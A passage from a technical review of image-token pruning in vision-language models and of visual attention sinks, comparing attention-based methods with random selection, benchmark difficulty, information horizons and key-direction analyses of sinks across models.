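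Half the tokens were clearly redundant for these tasks. The MMMU column adds little evidence, because Tong and colleagues found that models score almost as well on MMMU without any image.

The evidence that selecting tokens by attention removed the right half was weak from the start. In a control on a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues removed a random half after layer 2 instead. The score fell from 78.4 to 78.2 on A-OKVQA and from 70.0 to 68.3 on Flickr30k. Their comparison of running times also used random removal, this time before the first layer. A 13B model with half of its image tokens removed this way took 0.341 seconds per question, about as long as the intact 7B model, and scored higher (80.5 against 76.7).

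### Attention against random selection

In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested random selection as a serious competitor to other pruning methods. They also tested pooling, which averages groups of image tokens at the second layer instead of discarding any. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average performance on eight benchmarks as a percentage of the unpruned model's. SparseVLM is another method that ranks image tokens by attention from the text.

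| Method | 144 of 576 tokens kept | 64 of 576 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| Random selection | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| FastV, spread over the image | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| FastV reversed, keeping the least attended tokens | 70.8 | 61.8 |

Random selection and pooling beat the designed methods on nearly two thirds of the benchmarks, but SparseVLM beat both on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs.

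The reversed version of FastV did far worse than random selection, so attention does contain information about which tokens matter. Something else must be making FastV worse than chance. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to token position. In 8,910 examples from POPE, FastV kept tokens near the end of the image sequence much more often than others. The sequence runs row by row from the top of the image, so these tokens come from the bottom.

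To test this explanation, they divided the tokens into windows and made FastV keep a fixed number from each. This raised its score by 3.4 points with 144 tokens and by 9 points with 64, which supports the explanation. The corrected version still did slightly worse than random selection, so choosing tokens by attention in such an early layer brought no average benefit once the kept tokens covered the whole picture.

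In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) had found the same bias in a model with a SigLIP encoder and a Llama 2 backbone. When they used FastV to remove 75% of the image tokens after layer 3, the remaining tokens lay, on average, 80.7% of the way down the image. An even spread would give 50%, and keeping exactly the bottom quarter would give 87.5%, so FastV came close to removing the top three quarters of the image.

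Endo and colleagues attribute the bias to the backbone's rotary position encoding, which tends to weaken attention over longer distances. Tokens from the bottom of the image are closest to the question. The bias was smaller when they ranked the tokens at layers 8, 16 or 24.

This explanation depends on how FastV ranks tokens, which papers describe differently. Chen and colleagues define a token's rank by the average attention it receives from all other tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues and Endo and colleagues describe FastV as using only the attention from the last text position. Averaging over all positions could favour early tokens instead, because every later position can attend to them. Anyone reproducing FastV should check which version the code uses.

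### What the usual benchmarks miss

Endo and colleagues found that removing 75% of the image tokens after layer 3 affected some tasks far more than others. Scores fell by less than 8% on seven benchmarks that cover general questions, counting, diagrams, spatial relations and object hallucination. They fell by 42% on TextVQA and by 86% to 91% on four localisation tests, in which the model has to draw a box around a described object. Even removing half of the tokens lowered localisation scores by 45%.

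Earlier studies reported smaller losses on TextVQA. Endo and colleagues point out that those studies gave the model text that separate software had read from the image.

Wen and colleagues found a similar collapse in localisation. With 77.8% of the tokens removed, FastV kept 19% of the unpruned performance and random selection kept 23%. The scores change in steps of about one point, which suggests roughly 100 examples per test, too few for the difference between the two methods to mean much. A random sample of tokens can evidently show what is in a picture without preserving an object's exact edges.

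The other scores might have held up for two reasons. Tokens from the top of the image might have passed on their information in the first three layers, before they were removed, or the questions might need so little visual detail that the bottom of the image was enough. Endo and colleagues recorded which tokens FastV kept, then reran the model with all other image tokens removed before the backbone. Performance barely changed on any task, so the scores had not depended on transfer in the first three layers.

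Scores on most of the benchmarks, though not VizWiz and AI2D, fell substantially when the model had no image tokens, so most still required some visual information. A test can therefore depend on the image and still be too easy to show whether a pruning method selects tokens well. The encoder also lets patches exchange information, so the bottom tokens may have contained some information about the top of the image.

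### When attention becomes useful

Several corrections make attention a better guide to which image tokens to keep. Endo and colleagues leave out the position encoding when they rank tokens, also keep an evenly spaced sample of tokens, and do most of the pruning at a later layer. This improved localisation more than fivefold over FastV with similar compute, even though only 3.3% of the tokens remained in the second half of the backbone.

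Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, remove the positional trend by division. They fit a curve to the average attention at each relative position $x$ in the image sequence, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and divide each token's attention $a_i$ by it:

$$\hat a_i=\frac{a_i}{\mu e^{\sigma x_i}}$$

The second correction sets the attention to padding to zero. Padding is the blank area added to make an image square, and it can absorb attention even though it shows nothing. With 128 image tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two corrections raised FastV's average over ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. They also improved the averages of five other attention-based methods.

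The comparison with random selection is less direct because the scores come from different studies. On POPE, corrected FastV scored 83.1 with 128 tokens, while random selection scored 79.4 with 144 in tests by Wen and colleagues. On GQA, the two were almost equal, at 59.3 and 59.0. Uncorrected FastV scored similarly in both studies on these benchmarks, so the comparison is reasonable, but a test within one study would be better.

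Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, measured directly how well attention finds the relevant part of an image at different depths. They divided each image into eight regions and blocked one region at a time throughout the backbone. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the average negative log-probability of the words in the correct answer, a region's importance is

$$h_r=\mathcal{L}(\text{region } r \text{ blocked})-\mathcal{L}(\text{nothing blocked})$$

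They then checked whether the regions that received more attention from the text were more important. Each image came with two questions, so they could repeat the comparison using the attention from the other question. If attention merely goes to conspicuous objects, swapping the questions should make no difference.

In the early layers, attention matched importance poorly and depended little on the question. Both relationships were much stronger in the middle layers. The tests used 1,200 images from benchmarks on text, charts, infographics and diagrams.

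The depth of selection also affected performance. Kang and colleagues tested four depths for the final selection, with the same overall token budget, in Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, which all have 36 layers. The models kept an average of 84.9% of their unpruned performance with selection at layer 9, 92.8% at layer 18, 91.8% at layer 22 and 90.7% at layer 27. Selecting later means keeping fewer tokens to stay within the same budget, which may explain why performance fell after layer 18. Attention can therefore help to choose image tokens, but two layers is too early to rank them by it.

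### The information horizon

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, investigated when image tokens stop mattering altogether. They measure a token's information by how much the probability of the correct answer changes when the token is removed, in a setting where no other image token is left. The model runs normally up to layer $i$. It then continues once with only token $k$ from the image and once with no image tokens:

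$$I_i(k)=p_i(\text{only token } k)-p_i(\text{no image tokens})$$

Both terms are probabilities of the first word piece of the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also tried removing one token from the full set, but this was no better at selecting tokens and sometimes worse. Removing one token often barely changes the probability because the remaining tokens contain the same information.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tokens on important objects carry much more information than background tokens in the early layers. The differences shrink from about layer 9, and by layer 16 almost every token has an information value near zero on general questions. Pruning methods then have no differences left to use, which explains why they do no better than random selection in deep layers. Wu and colleagues use the term "information horizon" for the layer after which all image tokens can be removed without loss.

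| Model | Layers | Horizon on general questions | Horizon on reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 15–16 (normalised depth about 0.5) | 24 (0.75) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 (0.71) | About 27 (0.96) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 20 (0.56) | 34 (0.94) |

The general questions come from MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and the reading questions come from benchmarks such as TextVQA and OCRBench. These layers are approximate because Wu and colleagues read them from performance curves without a fixed threshold for what counts as a loss. A test on a new model should set that threshold in advance.

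Every model can discard its image tokens after the final layer, because the answer then depends only on the last position. A horizon near the end of the backbone is therefore not very informative. The horizon is informative for LLaVA-1.5, which can run half of its backbone without image tokens on general questions. It is much less so for Qwen2.5-VL, which can run only about one layer without them when reading text.

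Removing image tokens slightly too early can lower scores on some tasks. Wu and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B early with a method called DART, then either removed all remaining image tokens at layer 26 or kept a random quarter from layer 25 on. On TextVQA, the model scored 76.3 with full removal and 82.7 with a quarter kept, against 85.4 unpruned. The two pruned versions scored about the same on MME. This task dependence may also explain the conflicting findings on whether LLaVA models need image tokens in their upper layers.

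Wu and colleagues attribute the later horizon in Qwen2.5-VL to its stronger visual abilities. But InternVL3.5-8B is much more recent than LLaVA-1.5, and its horizon on general questions is only slightly deeper as a fraction of the backbone. The three models also differ in encoder, backbone, connector and training, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

Their other main result is that LLaVA-1.5-7B did 27.8% better on MME when they kept only the quarter of the tokens with the most information at layer 10 than it did without pruning. They suggest that the other tokens had distracted the model. But they used the correct answer to calculate the information, so the selection favoured tokens that pushed the model towards that answer, and some improvement could be expected even if the other tokens were not distracting.

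### Why a horizon does not prove transfer

If visual information moves into the text positions, we would expect a horizon, because the model can do without the image tokens once the question's positions contain what it needs. The depths in LLaVA-1.5-7B also fit this explanation. Skipping the image does the most damage at a normalised depth of about 0.25, and the horizon on general questions comes later, at about 0.5.

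However, the last position could also have read the answer directly from the image tokens before the horizon. Either pathway would leave the later image tokens unnecessary. A very easy question could also produce an early horizon, because it takes little visual information to answer.

The model may also still use image tokens that it can do without, as Salazar and colleagues found for recognition questions in Qwen3-VL-4B. If the horizon is meant to mark where the model stops using image tokens, removing them would then place it too early.

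Activation patching could separate these explanations. If replacing the image-token activations after the horizon with those from another picture changes the answer, the model still uses image tokens there, even though it can do without them. If the answer stays the same, patching different groups of text positions separately can show which ones hold the information.

### Losses in newer models

Much of the early evidence came from LLaVA-1.5. Newer models do well on tasks that LLaVA-1.5 could barely do, such as reading dense charts and documents, and pruning reduces accuracy much more on these tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their own pruning method and five existing ones, including FastV and SparseVLM, on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B.

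| Benchmark | No pruning | Five existing methods, 70% removed | Method by Kang and colleagues, 70% removed | Five existing methods, 90% removed | Method by Kang and colleagues, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.6 | 44.6–77.4 | 83.4 | 20.6–52.5 | 72.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 77.4 | 34.8–54.2 | 64.0 | 28.3–33.7 | 52.5 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 79.7 | 50.5–74.7 | 77.6 | 30.2–56.9 | 71.7 |
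| AI2D (diagrams) | 84.6 | 74.3–81.8 | 81.4 | 69.0–75.2 | 78.2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 55.8 | 52.6–55.2 | 56.2 | 49.6–52.6 | 52.9 |
| NoCaps (captions) | 110.4 | 103.4–110.1 | 107.3 | 83.7–104.9 | 103.9 |

Removing 70% of the image tokens hardly lowers scores on captioning and MMMU, but it can cut the ChartQA score by almost half. The choice of removal method matters most on the tasks with the largest losses. A claim that a model can do without 70% of its image tokens should therefore specify the task and the method.

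The method by Kang and colleagues selects tokens in two stages. Before the backbone, it uses attention inside the vision encoder to remove some tokens, but keeps more than the final budget allows. Halfway through the backbone, it uses attention from the text to choose the final set. At the 80% setting, the model keeps 36% of the tokens in the first half of the backbone and 20% in the second, an average of 28%. Methods that cut to 20% before the backbone use fewer tokens on average, so their scores are not strictly comparable with this method's. A control with equal token counts shows that the second selection itself improved performance.

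### Questions that survive random pruning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, developed a way to identify which questions test token selection. They take every question that the model answers correctly with all its image tokens, prune the tokens at random ten times, and count how often the answer stays correct. A question is easy if the answer stays correct 8 to 10 times, medium if 4 to 7 times, and hard if 0 to 3 times. They applied this method to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL.

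With 64 tokens, more than 80% of the questions in MME, POPE and the English version of MMBench were easy. In TextVQA, 48.5% were hard. A simple model shows why. Suppose that an image has $M$ tokens, that any one of $N$ tokens is enough to answer the question, and that $B$ tokens remain after random pruning. The probability of keeping at least one useful token is

$$p=1-\binom{M-N}{B}\bigg/\binom{M}{B}$$

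For $M = 576$ and $B = 64$, this gives an 11% chance of keeping at least one useful token if there is only one, 70% if there are ten, and 91% if there are twenty. A large dog covers many patches, and almost any of them may be enough to recognise it, while a small chart label may cover only one. If the answer requires three particular tokens together, the chance of keeping all three is about 0.13%.

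The pruning methods also differed more on hard questions. In LLaVA-1.5 with 64 image tokens, the gap between the best and worst method was 6.9 points on easy questions and 27.6 on hard ones. A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions will therefore understate the differences between methods.

Overall accuracy can hide losses in another way, because pruning also corrects some wrong answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B with 20% of the tokens kept, new correct answers (7.76%) almost offset new errors (8.85%). Many of these corrections may not come from better use of the image. Li and colleagues looked at the questions where LLaVA-1.5's answer became correct in every random trial. Without an image, the model also correctly answered about 45% of the questions corrected with 196 tokens left and 76% of those corrected with 16 left.

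Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of the unpruned model's correct answers that stay correct after pruning. This changes some rankings. In LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens, SparseVLM preserved 93.3% of these answers and another method, CDPruner, preserved 89.3%, but CDPruner had the higher benchmark score relative to the unpruned model, 96.9% against 88.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to answers that are correct only after pruning. That can't be the whole reason, because such answers can only raise the relative score above the preserved share, and SparseVLM's relative score is five points below its preserved share. Different scoring rules or different runs probably contributed as well.

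The number of tokens removed is also a poor guide to speed, because ranking the tokens takes time. On TextVQA with Qwen3-VL, the fastest method that preserved about 95% of the correct answers made the model only 1.23 times as fast. Another method that met the same target made the model slightly slower than it was without pruning.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

A model may do worse after pruning because the remaining tokens are too few to hold the necessary information or because the method kept the wrong ones. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, tried to separate these causes by searching for a good selection of tokens, regardless of how much computation the search took. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B.

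For each image, GPT-5.6-SOL wrote about 34 questions with reference answers. The search starts with no image tokens and adds them one at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining token and keeps the one that most increases the average score of the reference answers. For answer $j$ with $L_j$ word pieces, the score of a selection $S$ is

$$f_j(S)=\left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L_j}p_{j,\ell}(S)\right)^{1/L_j}$$

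where $p_{j,\ell}$ is the probability of word piece $\ell$ given the pieces before it. Each step uses a fresh random fifth of the questions. Cho and colleagues then tested the selection on benchmark questions that the search had not used for scoring. The search took about half an hour per image on an H100 chip, so it shows what is possible and is not a practical way to run a model.

In a smaller set of 180 images, Qwen3-VL-4B kept 93.4% of its full performance with 20% of its image tokens, averaged over three runs of the search. Cho and colleagues report 96.2% for the original setting in their control experiments. The best existing method reached 83.5%. Some of the generated questions resembled the benchmark questions, which could have helped the search. After Cho and colleagues removed the similar ones, the result was 91.4%, still well above the existing methods.

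On these figures, better selection would recover between about half and three quarters of the performance that the best existing method loses. The true share could be larger, because the search is not guaranteed to find the best possible selection. When the search used all the generated questions at every step, performance was 75.6%, below the best existing method's score. Cho and colleagues suspect that this version overfitted the generated questions.

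Practical methods may already be closing part of the gap. At its 80% pruning setting, Kang and colleagues' method kept 90.9% of Qwen3-VL-4B's performance, while the best of the five existing methods they tested kept 79.1%. Kang and colleagues used different benchmarks from Cho and colleagues, and their method can use the question when it selects tokens, whereas the search had to find one selection for all questions about an image. But both studies show that the large losses in newer models come partly from poor selection.

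### Token count, resolution and merging

The number of image tokens a model can spare could depend on three design choices: how many it starts with, the image resolution, and whether the connector merges neighbouring features before the backbone. A model that starts with many tokens may have more redundant ones, and there may be less to remove if the connector has already merged every four features into one.

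Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B twice with the same procedure, once normally and once with a pooling layer after the encoder that halved the number of image tokens.

| Model | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with all tokens | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
| Trained with all tokens, half removed after layer 2 | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| Trained and run with half the tokens, by pooling | 98.5 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 33.5 |

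Training with half the tokens lowered scores by one to two points, while removing half from the normally trained model barely lowered them. A model can therefore benefit from having more tokens at the start even if it doesn't need them all later. However, pooling reduced the detail in each region as well as the number of tokens, so the lower scores may not be due to token count alone. Chen and colleagues also did not prune the pooled model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that starts with fewer tokens can spare only a smaller share of them.

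Chen and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP suggest that removing image tokens may do more harm when a model has already compressed the image. InstructBLIP's connector reduces the image to a small number of tokens before the backbone. When half of these were removed after layer 2, the model's AI2D score fell from 45.5 to 43.1, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell only from 59.5 to 59.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the earlier compression, but the two models also differ in training and connector type.

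Wen and colleagues compare pooling with random selection while holding the model fixed, but they merge tokens inside a backbone trained on unmerged ones. Their comparison doesn't show what happens when a model learns with merged tokens from the start, as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 do. None of these pruning studies isolates the effect of image resolution, because the models that handle it differently also differ in encoder, backbone and training data.

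A controlled test would train four models on the same data, with low or high image resolution and with or without merging in the connector. High resolution with four-to-one merging can produce the same number of tokens as half that resolution without merging, which would separate the effect of token count from that of detail. The researcher would then remove tokens at random from each model and plot the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, separately for general questions, charts and localisation. Random removal avoids the position bias of attention and needs no adjustment between models. In models with DeepStack, the researcher must remove tokens before the backbone and drop the same positions from the features that enter later, because a cut after layer 2 would come before the last of those features arrive.

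## Image tokens that absorb attention

In many vision-language models, a few image tokens, often on an empty patch of background, receive a large share of the attention whatever the question is. Researchers call these tokens visual attention sinks. Pruning methods that rank image tokens by attention rely on the assumption that a token with a lot of attention matters to the question, which does not hold for sinks. Researchers disagree about where sinks come from and whether they carry any information.

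### Sinks in ordinary language models

Text-only models also have attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token in Llama and similar models can receive the most attention in 98% of attention heads. That token is usually a marker with no content.

A common explanation is that a position's attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. Its output at position $i$ is

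$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value, the vector that position $j$ passes on. If $v_j$ is close to zero, the head can give position $j$ 90% of its attention and still pass on very little.

The sink's key also has to attract every query, so the queries must share some direction. A key that points along this direction scores highly with all of them and acts like a constant bias towards one position. Small language models don't develop sinks when trained with attention weights that need not sum to one, which supports this account.

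The first token also has a special position. The usual rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys according to their position, and Ruscio (2025) points out that this leaves the first token unrotated, which gives the model a stable target. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks keep the other tokens from mixing too much, so they may be useful.

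Sinks usually occur at the same tokens as massive activations, which are values far above normal in a few fixed dimensions of the hidden state. The two are distinct, so *Mind the Spike* (2026) measures them separately on image tokens.

### Detecting visual sinks by their hidden dimensions

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, used massive activations to find sinks among image tokens. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ numbers, they compute

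$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}x[i]^2}}$$

The set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}$ contains the one or two dimensions in which the backbone's text sinks have extreme values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. An image token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so in a sink a single dimension accounts for at least $20^2/4096$, or 9.8%, of the vector's squared length. The threshold comes from 100 questions, on which the highly attended image tokens fell into two clearly separate groups.

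In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer. They occur in the same dimensions for image sinks and the start token. Kang, Kim and colleagues found the same match in LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, VILA-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, though the dimensions differ between backbones. They infer that models inherit visual sinks from their language backbones. However, a detector built from the text sink's dimensions can't find sinks that lack extreme values in those dimensions.

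These sinks lie mostly in the background, as do most image tokens. On Pascal-VOC, a set of images with labelled objects, 90.5% of the sinks and 82.9% of all image tokens were in the background. On COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. Sinks are therefore about half to two thirds as likely as image tokens overall to fall on a labelled object.

Kang, Kim and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B needs its sinks by blocking text positions from attending to them. This had little effect on POPE performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a clear drop. That drop is surprising, because LLaVA-1.5 can answer most POPE questions with only 64 random image tokens left. The random control blocked a new set of tokens at every layer, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, and this may have done more damage than blocking one fixed set. A second measurement, which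 doesn't depend on the control, showed that the sinks added much less to the hidden states at the text positions than other image tokens did.

### Moving the attention elsewhere

If the attention on sinks is wasted, a model might do better if that attention went to the rest of the image. Kang, Kim and colleagues propose Visual Attention Redistribution, which first selects heads that attend mainly to image tokens other than sinks. In these heads, it takes 60% of the attention from all sinks and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

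Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the first text token, 20% to image sinks, 20% to the rest of the image and 10% to other text. The method moves $0.6\times 70\% = 42$ points from the sinks to the rest of the image, which rises from 20% to 62%. Because 30 of those points come from the first text token, a better score doesn't show that image sinks in particular had been wasting attention.

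The method improved every reported benchmark score in all six models, usually by a small amount. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 64.5 to 64.7. The experimenters chose the settings using a tenth of the questions from some benchmarks and included those questions in the final scores, so the gains may be slightly too high. The method must select which heads to change, because redistributing attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce usable answers.

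### Sinks born in the vision encoder

Vision encoders can also produce sinks. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the encoder's output, before it reaches the backbone. They count a token as an encoder-born sink if its vector has a norm (length) above 100. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most vectors have norms below 60, and only three to five per image exceed 100.

Sinks that arise in the encoder remain distinct inside the backbone. Their large values are in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, whereas sinks that arise in the backbone have theirs in 1415 and 2533. Across 1,000 image-question pairs, each encoder-born sink received an average of 1.13% of the attention from the answer's text positions, each backbone-born sink 1.27% and each other image token 0.15%. These are probably shares of the attention within the image, not of all attention, because they add up to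 about 100% over 576 image tokens if an image has roughly four encoder-born sinks and seven backbone-born ones.

Other work from 2026 makes the same distinction. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the two types V-sinks and L-sinks. *Mind the Spike* excludes tokens that already have massive activations when they enter the backbone, in order to study the massive activations that the backbone creates.

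Luo and colleagues found signs that sinks formed in the vision encoder summarise the scene. Inside CLIP, these tokens receive attention from across the whole foreground or background, while an ordinary token receives it mainly from its neighbours. The researchers also isolated image tokens from each other in the backbone and converted them into words. In 300 cat pictures, the sinks often produced words for "cat", while other tokens did this far less often.

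They then tested whether a model can use this summary. GPT-4o rated 600 image-question pairs on how complex the image was and how much the question depended on the whole scene. The model answered each question twice, once with only the encoder-born sinks as visual input and once with only the other tokens. With the sinks alone, it did well on questions about the whole scene in simple images. Leaving the sinks out improved its results on detailed questions about complex images.

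This is better evidence than attention weights, but a simple image may come with a question the model can answer by guessing. Running the same questions with no image, and with four random tokens, would show how much of the performance came from the sinks.

### Training a model to use encoder-born sinks

Luo and colleagues also trained models with one connector for the sinks and another for the remaining tokens. A small network then weighted the two groups according to the question. The table gives the average score on GQA, ScienceQA, TextVQA and MMMU.

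| Encoder | Backbone | Standard model | Separate connectors with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Qwen2-0.5B | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| SigLIP | Phi-2 (3B) | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| SigLIP | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIP | Vicuna-7B | 56.5 | 56.6 |

The paper prints averages of 70.2 and 71.7 for Qwen2.5-3B, but its four individual scores give the values shown here.

Only the model with Phi-2 improved by much. Its largest gain, 9.6 points, was on TextVQA, which should benefit least from a summary of the scene. With the same backbone, separate connectors without weighting raised ScienceQA from 68.5 to 70.8. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra connector rather than from better use of the sinks.

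Comparing the four combinations also can't separate the encoder's effect from the backbone's, because no backbone appears with both encoders. Luo and colleagues report similar observations for CLIP and SigLIP, but the blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* describes the sinks inside SigLIP as very different from those inside CLIP. Anyone applying the norm threshold of 100 to a new encoder should first check how its norms are distributed.

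In already trained models, Luo and colleagues moved the sinks that arise in the encoder to the front of the image sequence, so that later tokens could attend to them. This changed the average score on the same four benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.42 points in InternVL2.5-4B, Phi-3.5-Vision, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D. Scores on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance.

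### Ten models under one definition

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) identifies sinks using V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs, where a box marks the relevant object. The paper counts an image token as a sink if it lies outside the box and receives at least 100 times an even share of the question's attention to the image.

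For each model, they report the layer where sinks receive the most attention, excluding the first quarter of the backbone. They call a model sink-bearing if its sinks receive more than 15% of the image attention in that layer.

| Model | Backbone | Sinks per image | Strongest token, as a multiple of the even share | Share of image attention held by sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 1,259 | 66% |
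| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 1,049 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 163 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 342 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 151 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 93 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 2,093 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 205 | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 444 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 488 | 81% |

The paper doesn't describe the multiples as belonging to the strongest token, but they can't be averages over all sinks. With about 3,300 image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, 3.9 sinks averaging 1,259 times the even share would together hold about 150% of the attention.

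Seven models count as sink-bearing and three do not, though the classification depends partly on the benchmark. On HR-Bench, which has larger images, the sinks in Qwen3-VL-2B receive 17% to 20% of the image attention, enough for the model to count as sink-bearing.

The sinks barely depend on the question and depend more on depth. When the experimenters replaced the question with a generic prompt, most of the same tokens remained sinks in the late layers. In the Qwen3-based models, sinks appear around the middle of the backbone and last until the second-to-last layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the tokens that receive the most attention vary most with the question in layers 18 to 21 of 36. *SAGE* (2026) also finds that attention follows the prompt in the middle layers and settles on fixed regions in the early and final ones. This fits the pruning results, in which selecting tokens by attention worked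 best around the middle layers.

### Keys that point the same way as the text sink's

Zhang, Martin and colleagues suspected that an image token becomes a sink when its key resembles that of the text sink, the text position that receives the most attention from the question. To test this, they measured

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{\langle k_j-\bar k,\;k_{t^\star}-\bar k\rangle}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_{t^\star}-\bar k\rVert}$$

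where $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_{t^\star}$ is the key of the text sink and $\bar k$ is the average image key. Subtracting the average removes whatever all image keys have in common. The result is 1 if the two keys then point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The experimenters averaged it over the heads of a layer.

They compared this measure with five others in the seven models that have sinks. The AUC in the table is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sink image token, so 50 is chance level.

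| Feature used to detect sinks | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Small value | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Small key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar attention scores from all question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key similar to the text sink's, without subtracting the average | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Key similar to the text sink's, after subtracting the average | 99.9 | 99.0 |

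Only the last measure worked in every model that had sinks. But among a thousand image tokens, about ten ordinary ones can rank above a sink even when the AUC is 99. This happened in Gemma-4-E2B, where only 7% of the highest-ranked tokens were sinks.

The first row measures the size of the whole hidden state, whereas Kang, Kim and colleagues looked for extreme values in particular dimensions, so the comparison also doesn't quite test their detector.

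The experimenters edited keys in the four models that have sinks and no sliding window (Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B) to test whether the key's direction causes the attention. Removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of the image attention to zero in the three models with a Qwen3 backbone. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

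In Pixtral-12B, the same edit only halved the share. The model's image keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component in that direction still stands out from the other image keys. Moving the image sink's key to the median of the image keys fixed this.

They also gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and these tokens then received 91% to 97% of the image attention. The removal experiment is more informative, because some effect like this is almost guaranteed when a token with the sink's key gets nearly the same score as the sink from every query.

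### What happens when the sinks are gone

For the full edit, Zhang, Martin and colleagues flagged every image token whose similarity to the text sink exceeded 0.5 and changed its key to

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j-\Big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle-\operatorname*{median}_{j'}\,\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\Big)\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key. This brings the token's component in that direction down to the typical value for the image and leaves the rest of its key, and its value, as they were. They skipped any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens were flagged.

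| Model | Attention on the text sink | Images where the most attended token is on the relevant object | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The attention went back to the text sink, which is why the paper calls it "borrowed". The relevant object gained no attention, and became the most attended part of the image only because the image sinks no longer ranked above it. The probabilities for the first word of the answer hardly changed.

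This is because the sinks' value vectors in these models are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and point in much the same direction as the text sink's. At the layer where sinks are strongest, they receive 29% to 77% of the image attention but contribute only 3% to 16% of the attention block's output.

Pruning experiments give weaker support. Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed up to three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens at one layer, sometimes keeping the sinks and sometimes dropping them. No answer changed in any setting, so the test could not show whether sinks matter more than other tokens.

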